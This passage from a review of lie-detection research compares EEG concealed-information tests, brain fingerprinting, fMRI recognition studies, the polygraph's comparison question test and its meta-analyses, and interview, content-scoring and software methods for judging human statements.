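Rissman and Murphy write that EEG versions of the test often classify more than 85% of people correctly, and that Rosenfeld's group has repeatedly reported sensitivity and specificity above 90% for the Complex Trial Protocol. Independent researchers have found similar figures. Using a cutoff of 900, Lukács and colleagues cleared 13 of 14 innocent people and caught 14 of 15 who hid their surname and used no countermeasures, for an AUC of 98%. A 2021 replication with 45 undergraduates and a mock burglary script cleared all 14 innocent participants and caught 15 of the 16 guilty ones who used no countermeasures.

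Both replications used the participant's own surname as the item to hide, even though the second had a burglary story. People have known their surname since childhood and respond to it many times a day, whereas a thief may have seen the stolen object only once. Lukács and colleagues acknowledge that personal details are generally easier to detect than details of a crime. *Review of recent studies and issues regarding the P300-based complex trial protocol* (2013), by Rosenfeld's group, reports that accuracy fell from about 90% to 75% when the group applied the Complex Trial Protocol to mock crimes. The group reports restoring accuracy by giving people feedback during the test to draw their attention to the crime item, by also using an earlier brain response called the N200, and by adding separate behavioral tests.

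Other experiments have tested more realistic memories. Meixner and Rosenfeld had people wear a small video camera for a day. The next day they tested 12 of them on words connected with what they had done, such as "grocery store", mixed with alternatives such as "movie theater". The test distinguished these 12 without error from 12 people who saw only irrelevant words. In another experiment, students "stole" an exam from a professor's mailbox, and the test worked as well a month later as it did immediately. But the only crime item tested was the exam itself, which the students had been told to take and were unlikely to forget.

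Investigators can use the same approach to look for details they do not know, as long as they can list the possibilities. Meixner and Rosenfeld had 12 people plan a mock terrorist attack, then looked for whichever item produced the largest P300. They flagged 10 of the 12 planners and no innocent participants, but identified only 21 of the 36 details of the plans.

Much recent work replaces the bootstrap with machine learning. *Neurophysiological Approaches to Lie Detection* (Taha, Baykara and Alakuş, 2025) reviews EEG studies from 2017 to 2024, most of which showed people familiar and unfamiliar faces. The reported accuracies run from about 81% to over 99%, and the review concludes that the method is promising. Many of the studies had only 10 to 49 participants, which is too few to support that much confidence. One team that reported 100% had trained its program on seven people and tested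 it on three. A program that is right 80% of the time would get all three right about half the time.

The highest figure, 99.88%, came from 27 people whose recordings the researchers had cut into overlapping segments to produce more data. That score is hard to interpret unless the program was tested only on people whose recordings were not used to train it, because it might otherwise be matching segments to recordings from its training. Rissman and Murphy describe another group whose program tried to classify memory from one EEG response at a time and was right 56% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

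### Brain fingerprinting

Lawrence Farwell and Emanuel Donchin published one of the first P300 tests in 1991. Farwell later founded a company to market a version he calls brain fingerprinting, which also uses crime items, irrelevant items and targets but analyzes the responses differently. Defense lawyers offered brain fingerprinting results in the Harrington murder case in Iowa.

Rosenfeld's method tests whether the P300 to the crime item is larger than the P300 to the irrelevant items. Farwell's program compares the shapes of the waves. In each of 1,000 bootstrap samples, it calculates whether the response to the crime items correlates more closely with the response to the targets, which the person certainly knows, or with the response to the irrelevant items. The verdict is "information present" if the crime items are closer to the targets in at least 90% of the samples, "information absent"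 if they are closer in 30% or fewer, and indeterminate otherwise. Farwell's program therefore clears an innocent person only if their response to the crime items looks like their response to the irrelevant items, whereas Rosenfeld's method clears anyone who stays below the cutoff.

Farwell also analyzes a longer stretch of the recording, up to 1.8 seconds after the item appears, which includes a later negative wave. He calls the combined response the P300-MERMER and says it is more accurate than the P300 alone.

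Farwell's claims are far stronger than anyone else's. *Brain fingerprinting field studies comparing P300-MERMER and P300 brainwave responses* (Farwell, Richardson and Richardson, 2012) reports 76 tests without an error. Some involved real crimes, and in some, participants could win $100,000 by beating the test. That record is impressive, but a method that is wrong 3% of the time would match it about one time in ten.

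Donchin became one of Farwell's critics. In *A comment on Farwell (2012)*, Meijer, Ben-Shakhar and colleagues (2012) reviewed 13 studies that Farwell had listed in support of the method, all with 100% accuracy. They found that only 30 participants came from peer-reviewed articles and that Farwell had counted some people more than once. They also objected to a change in the targets, which in 1991 had nothing to do with the crime and were used to show what the person's normal P300 looked like. Farwell now wants the targets to be facts about the crime as well, which the critics say makes it a different test.

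The critics' objection to the theory applies to every P300 test. Any event that violates a person's expectations can produce a P300, so the response is not a simple sign of memory. The critics still support using brain waves to detect concealed information. Farwell and Richardson (2013) replied in *Brain fingerprinting* that the method has an error rate below 1% when examiners follow Farwell's 20 standards, and that the critics had cited no data to the contrary.

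A New Zealand team then tried the method under those standards in *Detection of concealed knowledge via the ERP‐based technique Brain Fingerprinting* (Afzali, Seren‐Grace and colleagues, 2022). The team leased the equipment from Farwell's company, and Farwell trained the testers. They tested 31 students, each on a memorable event from their own life or another student's. The method gave 27 correct verdicts and one false positive, and the team excluded the other three students.

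Afzali and colleagues also tested 17 men on parole, using crimes the men had confessed to. The method gave eight correct verdicts, one false positive and three indeterminate results. Three men could not complete the test, and the team excluded two others. The false positive in each group shows that the method makes errors, but the samples are too small to establish the real error rate. The team sees potential in the method but does not consider it robust enough yet to detect criminals.

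### Recognition in the scanner

fMRI can look for recognition too. Ben-Shakhar reports that the few studies to use it for the Concealed Information Test had an average sensitivity of about 86% and specificity of about 92%. He points out that this is no better than EEG or a combination of bodily measures, which are much simpler to record, and doubts that scanning has a practical use here.

Brain scanning has been more useful for finding out what a recognition test measures. Rissman and his colleagues showed people 200 faces and, about an hour later, scanned them while they looked at the same faces mixed with 200 new ones. A classifier trained on the scans was 83% accurate at distinguishing old faces that people recognized from new faces that they correctly called new.

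Participants sometimes misremembered faces, so the team could test whether the classifier detected what they had seen or what they thought they had seen. When participants claimed to recognize a face, the classifier distinguished true recognition from false only 59% of the time. Among faces they called unfamiliar, it did no better than chance at identifying the ones they had seen before. Its performance also fell to chance when participants judged whether each face was male or female instead of trying to remember it. The classifier had learned to detect the experience of recognizing a face rather than whether the person had seen it, so a sincere but mistaken witness would look much like an accurate one.

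Richer memories are easier to detect. In a later study, Rissman's team had people wear a camera around the neck for three weeks, then scanned them while they looked at photographs from their own lives and other people's. The classifier was right 91% of the time when distinguishing participants' own events that they recognized from other people's events that they correctly rejected. Events from three weeks before the scan were as easy to classify as events from one week before. But participants made too few mistakes for the team to check whether false memories of real life look different from true ones in the scans.

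### What recognition proves

People who did not commit a crime, such as victims, witnesses and detectives, can still know details of it that the public does not. Peth and colleagues, whose work Rissman and Murphy describe, scanned people who had planned and carried out a mock theft, people who had only planned it, and people who had only read some of the details. The classifier could detect whether people knew a detail, but it could not reliably distinguish the three groups.

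A person can recognize a detail without lying. In the Complex Trial Protocol, the person presses a key to acknowledge each name and need not say anything false. Any lie would be in what the suspect told the police beforehand. A woman who says she has no idea how the victim died, yet reacts to the knife and to five other secret details, has probably given a false account. She may be the killer, or she may have seen her brother do it. If she overheard the details and has since forgotten where, she may believe her own denial.

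The lack of a reaction is also ambiguous, because a culprit may not have noticed the details or may have forgotten them. The same problem can hurt an innocent suspect who takes the test to support an alibi. Rissman and Murphy imagine investigators photographing the place where the suspect claims to have been and using the pictures as test items. If the suspect was there but paid no attention to the surroundings, the pictures may produce no P300, and investigators may wrongly conclude that the alibi is false.

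## The case for the polygraph

Investigators seldom have enough secret details for a Concealed Information Test. Honts, Thurber and Handler (2021), in *A comprehensive meta-analysis of the comparison question polygraph test*, estimate that even police in Japan, who rely on it most, used it in only about 0.6% of their criminal investigations in 2018. The comparison question test needs only an accusation, and polygraph examiners worldwide use it more than any other test. The examiner compares a person's bodily reactions to accusing questions with those to other uncomfortable questions.

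### From the interview to the charts

*Scientific Basis for Polygraph Testing* (Nelson, 2015) gives the examiners' own account of the procedure. Raymond Nelson was president of the American Polygraph Association when he wrote it and also worked with the Lafayette Instrument Company, which makes polygraphs.

Two sensors, on the chest and abdomen, record breathing. Electrodes on the palm or fingers record skin conductance, which rises with sweating, and an inflatable cuff records heart rate and relative changes in blood pressure. Many examiners also use a motion sensor to detect attempts to distort the readings by moving.

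An examination begins with an interview. The examiner obtains consent, discusses the case and goes over every question, so that the examiner and the person being tested understand it the same way. Usually there is also a practice test, in which the person lies about something trivial. According to the National Research Council, examiners may use this test to convince people that the instrument will catch any lie, sometimes by tricking them. Nelson says that the practice test is only meant to familiarize people with the procedure, and cites studies in which the polygraph worked on people who knew exactly how it operates.

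The accusing questions are blunt, such as "Did you rob the bank on Friday?" An older kind of test compared reactions to these with reactions to neutral questions such as "Is today Monday?", but an innocent person may well find a question about a robbery more upsetting than one about the day of the week. The comparison question test therefore uses questions that should worry an innocent person too, such as "Have you ever stolen a small object from your place of work?" This is called a probable-lie question, because many people have done so and the examiner steers them into denying it. In the directed-lie version, the examiner tells the person to answer such a question falsely.

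A bank robber lies in answer to both kinds of question but has more to fear from the one about the robbery. An innocent person answers that one truthfully and, according to the theory, worries more about the comparison question on petty theft. The examiner therefore expects the robber to react more strongly to the robbery question and the innocent person to the comparison question.

In *The comparison question polygraph test*, Honts and Reavy compared probable-lie and directed-lie questions in a mock crime experiment with 250 paid participants. Honts and colleagues report that direct comparisons have generally found no significant difference between the two types of question. This matters because directed lies are easier to standardize and do not require examiners to manipulate anyone into a denial.

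### Adding up the scores

Examiners ask the set of questions at least three times. In the seven-position scoring system, they compare each reaction to an accusing question with the reaction to a nearby comparison question, and score the difference from −3 to +3. A negative score means the person reacted more strongly to the accusing question.

Suppose that $500 is missing from a safe. The first time the examiner asks "Did you take the money?", the suspect's skin conductance rises much more than it did for the comparison question (−2), blood pressure rises slightly more (−1), and breathing changes equally for both (0). The score for that question in that round is −3. Three questions, three rounds and three kinds of signal give 27 scores, which add up as follows:

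| Accusing question | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Subtotal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did you take the money? | −3 | −1 | 0 | −4 |
| Did you take the money from the safe? | −2 | +1 | −1 | −2 |
| Did you take the money on Friday? | +1 | −2 | 0 | −1 |
| Grand total | | | | **−7** |

With hypothetical cutoffs of −6 for "deceptive" and +6 for "truthful", this suspect fails. Real cutoffs vary between scoring systems. A second examiner who scored two of the slight differences as 0 instead of −1 would get −5, which is inconclusive.

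Nelson describes how examiners can choose cutoffs from the scores of people known to have been lying or telling the truth. A common aim is to keep errors to 5% or less. Some scoring rules also let examiners look at the subtotals when the grand total is inconclusive.

This scoring is more disciplined than an examiner's impression of a nervous suspect, and computer programs can do it too. But the 5% figure holds only if the suspect reacts like the truthful people in the earlier sample. Unlike in a Concealed Information Test, the examiner cannot calculate the false positive rate in advance, because nobody knows how much an innocent person will fear being accused of taking $500.

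### The examiners' evidence

Honts and colleagues point out that people who judge without an instrument whether someone is lying are right only about 54% of the time. Police officers do no better than the public, though officers lean toward disbelief and the public toward belief. The review *Lie Detection* finds that people do better with physiological methods than with nonverbal cues, but it places all the available methods well below the standard of proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

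Charles Honts of Boise State University has studied the comparison question test since 1980. His co-author Mark Handler worked for Converus, a lie detection company. Their team collected every English-language study that met its criteria. These studies provided 138 datasets with 11,053 verdicts, all from tests about specific incidents.

Their main measure is the correlation between the truth and the verdict. Guilty people count as −1 and innocent people as +1. A deceptive verdict counts as −1, an inconclusive one as 0 and a truthful one as +1. The correlation would be 1 if every verdict were correct and 0 if the verdicts were unrelated to guilt. The pooled correlation was 0.69, which the team converts to an AUC of 0.91.

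The team used 11 studies from the middle of the range, with 998 verdicts between them, to estimate how much a verdict should change the probability that a defendant in a US state court is guilty. About 66% of those charged in these courts plead guilty or are convicted. If we treat that as the share who are guilty, a truthful result lowers the probability of guilt from 66% to about 19%, and a deceptive result raises it to about 90%. An ordinary person's judgment changes it by only five or six points. If one of three suspects is guilty, a deceptive result raises the probability from 33% to about 70%, so about three in ten of the people who fail would be innocent.

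Nelson gives a mean accuracy of 89% for tests about a specific incident, with a 95% range from 83% to 95%.

### Why the reviews disagree

The National Research Council's committee was much more selective, accepting 52 laboratory datasets, which covered 3,099 examinations, and only seven field datasets. In the laboratory, the median AUC was 0.85 for 37 comparison question tests and 0.88 for 13 Concealed Information Tests, a difference that was not statistically significant. The median for the seven field datasets was 0.89.

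| Source | Studies | Result | Treatment of inconclusive tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Research Council, laboratory | 37 datasets | Median AUC 0.85 | Middle category, where reported |
| National Research Council, field | 7 datasets | Median AUC 0.89 | Middle category, where reported |
| Honts and colleagues, all studies | 135 datasets | Correlation 0.69, converted to AUC 0.91 | Halfway between right and wrong |
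| Honts and colleagues, mid-range studies | 11 studies | 86% of verdicts correct | Dropped |

Part of the gap comes from the choice of studies. Honts and colleagues deliberately included work that earlier reviewers had considered substandard, to test whether study quality and setting affect accuracy. They also had 59 datasets that appeared after the council finished collecting. Most importantly, they used 50 field datasets, in which the correlation was 0.76, compared with 0.64 in experiments. Converted in the same way as the overall figure, these are AUCs of about 0.95 and 0.88. The two reviews' laboratory estimates are therefore close, and the reviewers disagree mainly about whether to trust field studies, which usually rely on a confession to establish who was guilty.

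The 86% figure excludes inconclusive tests. In the 11 mid-range studies, 10% of guilty people and 18.3% of innocent people got no verdict. Among those who did, the test flagged 91.6% of the guilty and cleared 78.9% of the innocent. When inconclusive tests are counted, it flagged about 82% of all the guilty people and cleared about 64% of all the innocent ones. With equal numbers of each, the test would get about 73% of people right. An examiner who can test the person again may prefer the 86% figure, but the 64% is more relevant to an innocent suspect who wants to be cleared.

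Honts and colleagues say that the council ignored inconclusive results, but the council reports that it treated "inconclusive" as an intermediate score in the 34 laboratory datasets that reported three outcomes. Hanley and McNeil's reader did the same with uncertain brain scans. The alleged omission therefore does not explain the difference between the AUCs.

Iacono and Ben-Shakhar (2019), in *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique*, reviewed the research published since the council's report. They mainly object that the polygraph's supporters cite the council to support claims of 90% accuracy. An AUC of 0.85 means only about 77% of verdicts are correct, if the scores of liars and truthful people follow bell curves of equal width and the cutoff is equally accurate for both groups. Iacono and Ben-Shakhar conclude that the quality of the research has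 changed little and that the test's error rate is still unknown. Honts and colleagues call most of the review's arguments unsupported speculation.

Results also vary widely around the averages. In laboratory studies where the test wrongly flagged about 10% of truthful people, it caught between 43% and 100% of liars. The National Research Council found that the type of test, the quality of the study and the source of funding explained little of this variation. Honts and colleagues found correlations from 0.10 to 0.99 and warn against assuming that every comparison question test is accurate.

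The council concluded that specific-incident tests, given to people untrained in countermeasures, tell lies from truth "at rates well above chance, though well below perfection". It believes its accuracy figures are probably too high for real investigations, because polygraph studies have the same advantages as early trials of medical tests. In those trials, experts test patients with clear-cut conditions, and the tests seldom work as well in general use.

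### Should an innocent person fear the comparison question more?

Critics object mainly to the theory. An innocent suspect knows that the accusation could lead to prison and the question about office supplies could not, so it is not obvious why the second should be more frightening. The National Research Council gives the example of a loyal weapons scientist, who might well react more strongly to "Have you committed espionage?" than to "Have you ever taken something that did not belong to you?" The same could be true of someone who has been wrongly accused before, or who thinks the examiner has already decided they are guilty.

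Supporters have proposed several theories to explain the test. One is that lying creates a conflict between the habit of honesty and the wish to deceive, and another is that people react because they fear punishment. The council found that these theories predict strong reactions in liars but also allow for them in some truthful people. It knew of no mock crime study that had independently checked whether truthful people find the comparison questions at least as stimulating as the accusations.

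The result also depends on the examiner's skill. A comparison question that is too mild makes an innocent person look guilty, and one that is too upsetting can let a guilty person pass. Examiners choose probable-lie questions for each person after talking to them, so an examiner who already suspects the person could bias the result without meaning to.

Nelson replies that the polygraph records reactions to two kinds of question rather than measuring lies, and that the scores of liars and truthful people differ enough to tell the groups apart. That may be enough for testing people like those in the studies, but it doesn't show that the test would work on someone with far more to lose.

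Honts and colleagues tested whether higher stakes make the polygraph less accurate. The correlation was 0.61 in experiments with no incentive, 0.65 in those with some incentive and 0.76 where there were real consequences. They conclude that laboratory studies underestimate the polygraph's accuracy. This is evidence against the idea that fear makes the test useless. However, the highest figure comes from field studies, which also differ from experiments in other ways, including how the researchers decided who was guilty, so the effect of stakes cannot be isolated. Within the experiments alone, the effect of incentives was not statistically significant.

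Better sensors cannot clear an innocent person who really reacts more strongly to the accusation, so the National Research Council expected only modest gains from further work on technique.

### Admissions

Many examiners value the polygraph for what people tell them during the examination. When the chart shows a strong reaction, the examiner may say that the person seems to have a problem with that question and ask why. Some people then admit to something they had been hiding. Others confess before the test because they expect it to expose them.

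An admission can be useful even if the test is inaccurate. The council compares the polygraph with older rituals, such as placing a wafer on a suspect's tongue, which also seem to have produced confessions because people believed in them. Belief in the polygraph may be enough to produce admissions, so a large number of them does not show that the charts can distinguish liars from truthful people.

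The interview is also where a false positive can do the most harm. Honts and colleagues describe testimony by an FBI polygraph supervisor in a 2016 criminal case. The FBI strongly emphasized not missing guilty people, showed almost no concern about flagging innocent ones, and treated inconclusive results as signs of deception. Honts had estimated from government data that only 17% of innocent people would avoid interrogation under this policy. The rest would be questioned by someone who had reason to think they were lying, and some might falsely confess. Experiments have found that neither police officers nor polygraph examiners can reliably tell false confessions from true ones.

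Polygraph results can also help an innocent suspect if the authorities act on them. Honts and colleagues cite a survey of wrongful convictions in which 62.9% of the polygraph tests that defendants took before conviction had supported their innocence.

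## The case for judging behavior and speech

Most lie detection involves no instrument. A detective, manager or parent listens to an account, watches the speaker and decides whether to believe it. Psychologists have tested this ability hundreds of times, mostly with discouraging results. The case for judging behavior and speech is stronger when the method focuses on what people say and uses questions that liars and truthful people will answer differently.

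### What unaided judges achieve

In the usual experiment, some people make true statements and others make false ones, about things such as their opinions or an event they have just watched. Other people then decide which statements are lies. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 reports of such experiments, with 4,435 speakers and 24,483 judges. The judges did not know the speakers, had no special training or equipment, and decided on the spot. On average, they were right 54% of the time, when guessing would normally give 50%. This is the figure that Honts and colleagues contrast with the polygraph.

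The judges recognized 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths, so they disbelieved 39% of the truthful statements. If one person in ten were lying, about 12% of the people such judges disbelieved would be liars, barely more than the 10% in the whole group.

The judges leaned toward believing everyone, accepting about 56% of all statements as true, so the 61% doesn't show that people are good at recognizing honesty. In studies where judges caught more lies, they also cleared fewer truthful speakers, which Bond and DePaulo attribute mostly to how suspicious the judges were. The judges' performance on a measure that doesn't depend on suspicion corresponds to an AUC of about 0.57, if the scores follow bell curves of equal width. That is almost exactly what Lee's brain-scan classifier achieved on single rounds of the money game, and far below the polygraph's laboratory median of 0.85.

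Like police officers, other professionals do no better than the public at detecting lies. Bond and DePaulo found 20 comparisons in which professionals, including judges, psychiatrists, job interviewers and auditors, evaluated the same statements as other people. The nonprofessionals did better by 0.025 standard deviations, a difference well within chance. Across the whole literature, professionals were more skeptical, believing 52% of statements compared with 56% for others, so their experience may have raised their threshold for believing a statement without improving their accuracy.

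The average could still include a few people who are gifted at detecting lies. According to Science News' *Lie defectives*, Bond and DePaulo looked for them and found that the best individual scores, about 75%, were no higher than guessing would have produced among so many people. Someone who flips a coin for 20 statements gets at least 15 right about 2% of the time, so about 20 out of 1,000 coin-flippers would appear skilled by chance.

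These findings come from brief encounters between strangers, with no chance to check the story. Outside the laboratory, people can wait for evidence such as a receipt or a witness. The 54% figure measures how much people can learn from the speaker alone.

### Why demeanor carries little information

Hartwig and Bond's *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (2011) compares two explanations for failures to detect lies. People may be looking for the wrong signs, or there may be few good signs to look for.

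People look for some of the wrong cues when judging whether someone is lying. Levine (2018) notes that people everywhere believe liars avoid eye contact, but Verschuere and his co-authors cite meta-analytic evidence that they do not. The belief rests on a picture of liars as tormented by guilt. Bond and DePaulo point out that most everyday lies cause little anxiety or shame and that liars justify them easily. Many liars therefore show no signs of distress, while a truthful person who fears being disbelieved may show plenty.

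There is some evidence for the second half of that argument. When judges saw only silent video, they believed 54% of speakers who had no particular reason to be convincing and 47% of those who did, counting liars and truth-tellers together. Wanting to be believed made people look less honest, which is much the same problem an innocent suspect has with a polygraph.

Liars can also control the signs that listeners expect. Neuroscience News' *Clues That Suggest People Are Lying May Be Deceptive* describes an experiment by University of Edinburgh psychologists, an interactive game in which speakers could lie and listeners had to guess when they did. Listeners treated hesitations and hand gestures as signs of lying, but speakers produced more of both when they were telling the truth. The researchers concluded that liars were suppressing them.

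Knowing the right signs would help only a little, because they are weak. In 2003 Bella DePaulo and her colleagues pooled 1,338 estimates of 158 possible cues to deception, from blinking to the length of an answer, and found most of them unreliable. *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection* (Verschuere, Lin and colleagues, 2023) cites a median difference of 0.10 standard deviations between liars and truth-tellers across 88 of these cues. With a difference that small, the two groups overlap by 96%, and a judge who relied on one such cue and measured it perfectly would rate a random liar as more deceptive than a random truth-teller about 53% of the time.

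Defenders of nonverbal cues object that skeptical reviews have relied on this one meta-analysis for two decades, and that the lies people tell in laboratories hardly matter to them. The second objection is reasonable, but the evidence on it is mixed. In 20 studies that deliberately varied how much speakers wanted to be believed, motivated speakers' lies were slightly easier to tell from their truths, by 0.17 standard deviations. Comparisons across the whole literature showed no such difference. Bond and DePaulo also report that accuracy was within a few percentage points of 50% for judgments of high-stakes lies and for judgments by long-term acquaintances.

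Judges did worst when they could only watch:

| What the judges had | Correct judgments |
|---|---|
| Picture without sound | 50.5% |
| Sound without picture | 53.0% |
| Picture and sound | 54.0% |

In experiments that compared these conditions directly, adding video to audio made no significant difference to how well judges detected lies. Judges who read a transcript did better than those who watched silent video, and about as well as those who heard the speaker. The little useful information judges had therefore seems to have been mostly in the words.

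### Adding up weak cues

An obvious remedy is to use many weak cues together. If the cues are independent of one another and equally informative, the combined difference between liars and truth-tellers grows with the square root of their number:

combined difference = d × √k

Twenty-five independent cues, each with a difference (d) of 0.10 between liars and truth-tellers, would give a combined difference of 0.5, or an AUC of about 0.64. Matching the polygraph's AUC of 0.85 would take more than 200 such cues.

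Real cues do worse than this formula predicts, because they overlap. Someone who speaks more slowly probably also pauses more, so counting both adds little. The formula also assumes that the observer weights each cue correctly, and few people could do that during a conversation. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States spent $900 million on a program that trained airport officers to watch for 92 cues. Verschuere and colleagues report that training of this kind has had limited success.

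A computer can weigh the cues, but it has to learn the weights from examples, and with many cues and few examples it will learn some patterns that arose by chance. The psychologist Leanne ten Brinke studied emotional appeals to the public, some of them made by people who turned out to be murderers. In her earlier research, a raised eyebrow, a smile, fewer words and more tentative language such as "I guess" together predicted who was truthful with 90% accuracy. UBC Magazine's *Why spotting a liar can be harder than you think* reports that when she tried the same signs on new cases, they did not generalize.

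The individual cues may also be weaker than they look. Timothy Luke's simulations in *Lessons From Pinocchio* showed that small studies and selective publication could have greatly inflated many of the reported effects. Suppose the true difference on some cue is 0.10 standard deviations, and a researcher compares 20 liars with 20 truth-tellers. The result reaches statistical significance only if the difference in that sample is at least 0.64. If journals print only the significant results, every printed estimate will be more than six times too large, and averaging them will not correct the error. This also matters for the methods below, because psychologists who recommend a cue for practical use naturally choose from those with the largest published effects.

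### Asking better questions

Some psychologists accept that liars show few signs of lying and try to elicit more. Vrij is the best-known advocate of this approach. Vrij (2019) divides theories of why liars might behave differently into those about emotion and mental effort and those about how people present themselves to others. Methods that raise mental load share the fMRI tests' assumption that lying takes extra mental effort. If that is right, an interviewer can make the interview harder for everyone, for example by asking for the story in reverse order, and expect liars to cope worse.

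Another method is to ask questions that a liar has not prepared for. Two suspects who falsely claim to have had dinner together will probably have agreed on what they ate and who paid, but they may not have discussed where the door was. The interviewer can ask each of them to sketch the restaurant, then compare the sketches.

Interviewers can also hold back evidence until a suspect has given an account, a method called the strategic use of evidence. Suppose the police have footage of a suspect's car near a burgled warehouse at nine in the evening. If the interviewer shows it at the start, a guilty suspect can invent a harmless reason for being there. If the interviewer first asks where the suspect went that evening and who else uses the car, a guilty suspect is likely to leave out the trip, while an innocent one has no reason to hide it. The footage then contradicts the guilty suspect's account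 but fits the innocent suspect's.

Judging behavior and speech is attractive because a good question could, in principle, widen the gap between how liars and truthful people respond, which a better scanner cannot do.

How well these questioning methods work depends on how truthful people respond. Telling a story backward is hard for them too, and some will hesitate and make mistakes. Honest people who ate together may remember the restaurant differently, and an innocent driver may leave out a short trip because they forgot it or are hiding an affair. A contradiction shows that part of an account is false, but not that the speaker knew it was.

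Bond and DePaulo found that judges were better at sorting truths from lies when speakers had not had time to prepare, as advocates of unexpected questions would predict, but the advantage was only 0.14 standard deviations. People who talked with the speaker did not detect lies significantly better than people who watched, so any improvement would have to come from the questions rather than from taking part in the conversation. Small studies of new questioning methods may have the inflated effects that Luke describes.

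### Scoring the content of a statement

If the words carry most of the information, an evaluator can set demeanor aside and work from a transcript. Psychologists developed the most widely used method, criteria-based content analysis, to assess children's testimony about sexual abuse. It assumes that people describe events they remember differently from events they invent. The evaluator rates the transcript on 19 criteria, commonly scoring each 0 if absent, 1 if present and 2 if strongly present.

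Take two alibis. One suspect says, "I was at the cinema. I watched a film and went home." The other says, "I got there late because the bus broke down by the bridge. The man next to me kept asking his daughter what was going on. I think it was screen two. No, three, because we had to go upstairs." An evaluator using four of the criteria might score them like this:

| Criterion | First alibi | Second alibi |
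|---|---|---|
| Amount of detail | 0 | 2 |
| Unexpected complications | 0 | 2 |
| Descriptions of what people did or said to one another | 0 | 1 |
| Corrections the speaker makes unprompted | 0 | 2 |
| **Total** | **0** | **7** |

People associate some of these features with lying. A nervous liar might avoid correcting himself because he thinks it looks suspicious, whereas someone recalling a real event corrects himself without thinking.

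Reality monitoring, the other main method, comes from research on how people tell their own memories from things they have imagined. The evaluator looks for details of sights, sounds, places, times and feelings, which should be more common in memories of real events. Signs of reasoning, such as "it must have been late, because it was dark", count against the account because they suggest the speaker worked out the scene instead of remembering it.

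Both methods are limited because they look for signs of experience rather than signs of lying. The second suspect may have gone to the cinema a week earlier and moved the evening to the night of the crime. His account would still score 7, because everything in it except the date would be true. The first suspect may be telling the truth but not be very talkative, so a low score is poor evidence of a lie. Age and verbal skill also affect how rich an account is, and there is no fixed total above which a statement counts as true, so the error rate depends on the evaluator as well as on the criteria.

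Untrained judges may also be unable to use all the criteria. The Aberdeen Report Judgment Scales, a related system, has 52 cues and takes three weeks to learn. Verschuere and colleagues investigated how much of this people could do without.

### Judging detail and nothing else

They reasoned that people with too much information often decide better when they use only the most informative part of it. They cite research on predicting which offenders will commit new crimes, in which age and criminal record alone did as well as an algorithm with 137 inputs. To detect lies, they chose to use the amount of detail in a statement, and in some experiments the amount of checkable detail.

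Checkable details are especially useful for judging whether someone is lying. A liar can make up facts about a walk in the park, but if he names a friend he met or a shop where he paid by card, the police can check. If he leaves such details out to be safe, his account will have fewer of them than an honest one.

In the first experiment, 39 students read handwritten alibis. Those who judged directly whether the writer was lying gave honest and false alibis nearly the same ratings, while those who rated only how checkable the alibis were rated the honest ones 0.89 standard deviations higher. In two larger experiments, with 338 people in total, the difference was 1.05 standard deviations for ratings of checkable detail and 1.11 for ratings of detail of any kind. For people who judged freely, it was 0.06, although they had money at stake.

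These large effects describe how consistently the judges rated honest alibis higher on average, which is easier than sorting individual alibis. To measure sorting, the team averaged all the ratings for each of the 64 alibis. The AUC was between 0.71 and 0.75 for the two kinds of detail, and between 0.53 and 0.61 for free judgment. The team then took the best cutoff from one experiment and applied it to the other. Ratings of detail sorted 65% to 67% of the alibis correctly and ratings of checkable detail 69% to 70%, compared with 50% to 52% for free judgment. This test is less strict than the team suggests in calling it the strictest guard against fitting a cutoff to chance patterns in the data, because both experiments used the same 64 alibis and only the judges were new. A fourth experiment used new material, interview transcripts in German, and found a smaller effect of 0.75.

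Two further experiments tested whether the instruction itself accounted for the effect. Telling judges that the purpose was to catch liars made little difference, so they did not fall back on stereotypes. Asking judges to rate how much speakers looked away produced a difference of only 0.21, compared with 1.73 for rating how detailed their answers were, so ignoring most of the information helps only if the remaining cue is useful.

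In the most realistic test, four interviewers questioned 44 people face to face, who earned a reward if the interviewer found them credible. The interviewers scored detail from 0 to 10 and believed anyone who got six or more. They cleared 21 of the 23 truthful people and caught 14 of the 21 liars, for an accuracy of 79%. That is impressive for a rule anybody can learn in a minute, but with only 44 people, the true accuracy could plausibly be from 65% to 89%. A third of the liars were believed even though nobody had told them what the interviewers were scoring.

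The team also compared rating detail alone with using a short checklist. Zickfeld and Elbæk, in *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*, list its four cues as detail, emotion, unexpected complications and admissions of memory gaps, all of which resemble the criteria that content analysts use. In two experiments, people who rated only detail were right 59% and 66% of the time, compared with 54% and 59% for people who used the checklist. The evidence from the first experiment is weak, with a Bayes factor of 2.45, meaning that the results were only about two and a half times as likely if the single cue was better as if it made no difference.

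The checklist result does not show how well a trained evaluator would do with all 19 criteria. But Verschuere's untrained judges, who rated the overall level of detail, also did better than trained coders who counted details in the same statements word by word. The 59% to 66% range is probably a better estimate of what one person can achieve with this rule than the higher figures, which come from pooling many people's ratings or from a single small set of interviews.

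### Software that judges statements, voices and faces

James Pennebaker, a psychologist, built a program that counts the words in a text by category. In his research, liars used fewer first-person pronouns, more negative emotion words and fewer words such as "except" and "but", which distinguish what happened from what did not. The program correctly classified 67% of a set of true and false statements about abortion, compared with 52% for human judges.

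Researchers can also train a language model to find its own patterns in statements already labeled true or false. This gives the model more information to use, but it may also learn misleading patterns. A model trained on statements about abortion may only have learned how people sound when they argue for a position they do not hold. Researchers would have to measure its accuracy on alibis in a separate test with different speakers and a different subject, like the one that ten Brinke's cues failed.

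Voice stress analysis, which tries to detect lying from the sound of the voice, has done badly in independent tests. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik (2019), in *The politics of deceptive borders*, describe a trial in which one such system caught only 15% of the liars. They call this worse than chance, but whether it was depends on how many truthful people the system also flagged. The National Research Council found little or no scientific basis for the technique. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions spent three years and £2.4 million trying another voice product and decided it was not useful.

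Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik also examined a system for detecting deception from faces, built for a European border project. Its developers filmed 32 people answering 13 questions. Those assigned to deceive received a false identity and packed a suitcase containing soap powder in place of drugs. Software cut the film into one-second pieces and described each by 38 features, such as blinks of the left eye, head movements and reddening of the face. A neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, learned to tell the deceptive pieces from the truthful ones. On people left out of its training, it recognized 74% of the deception and 76% of the truth.

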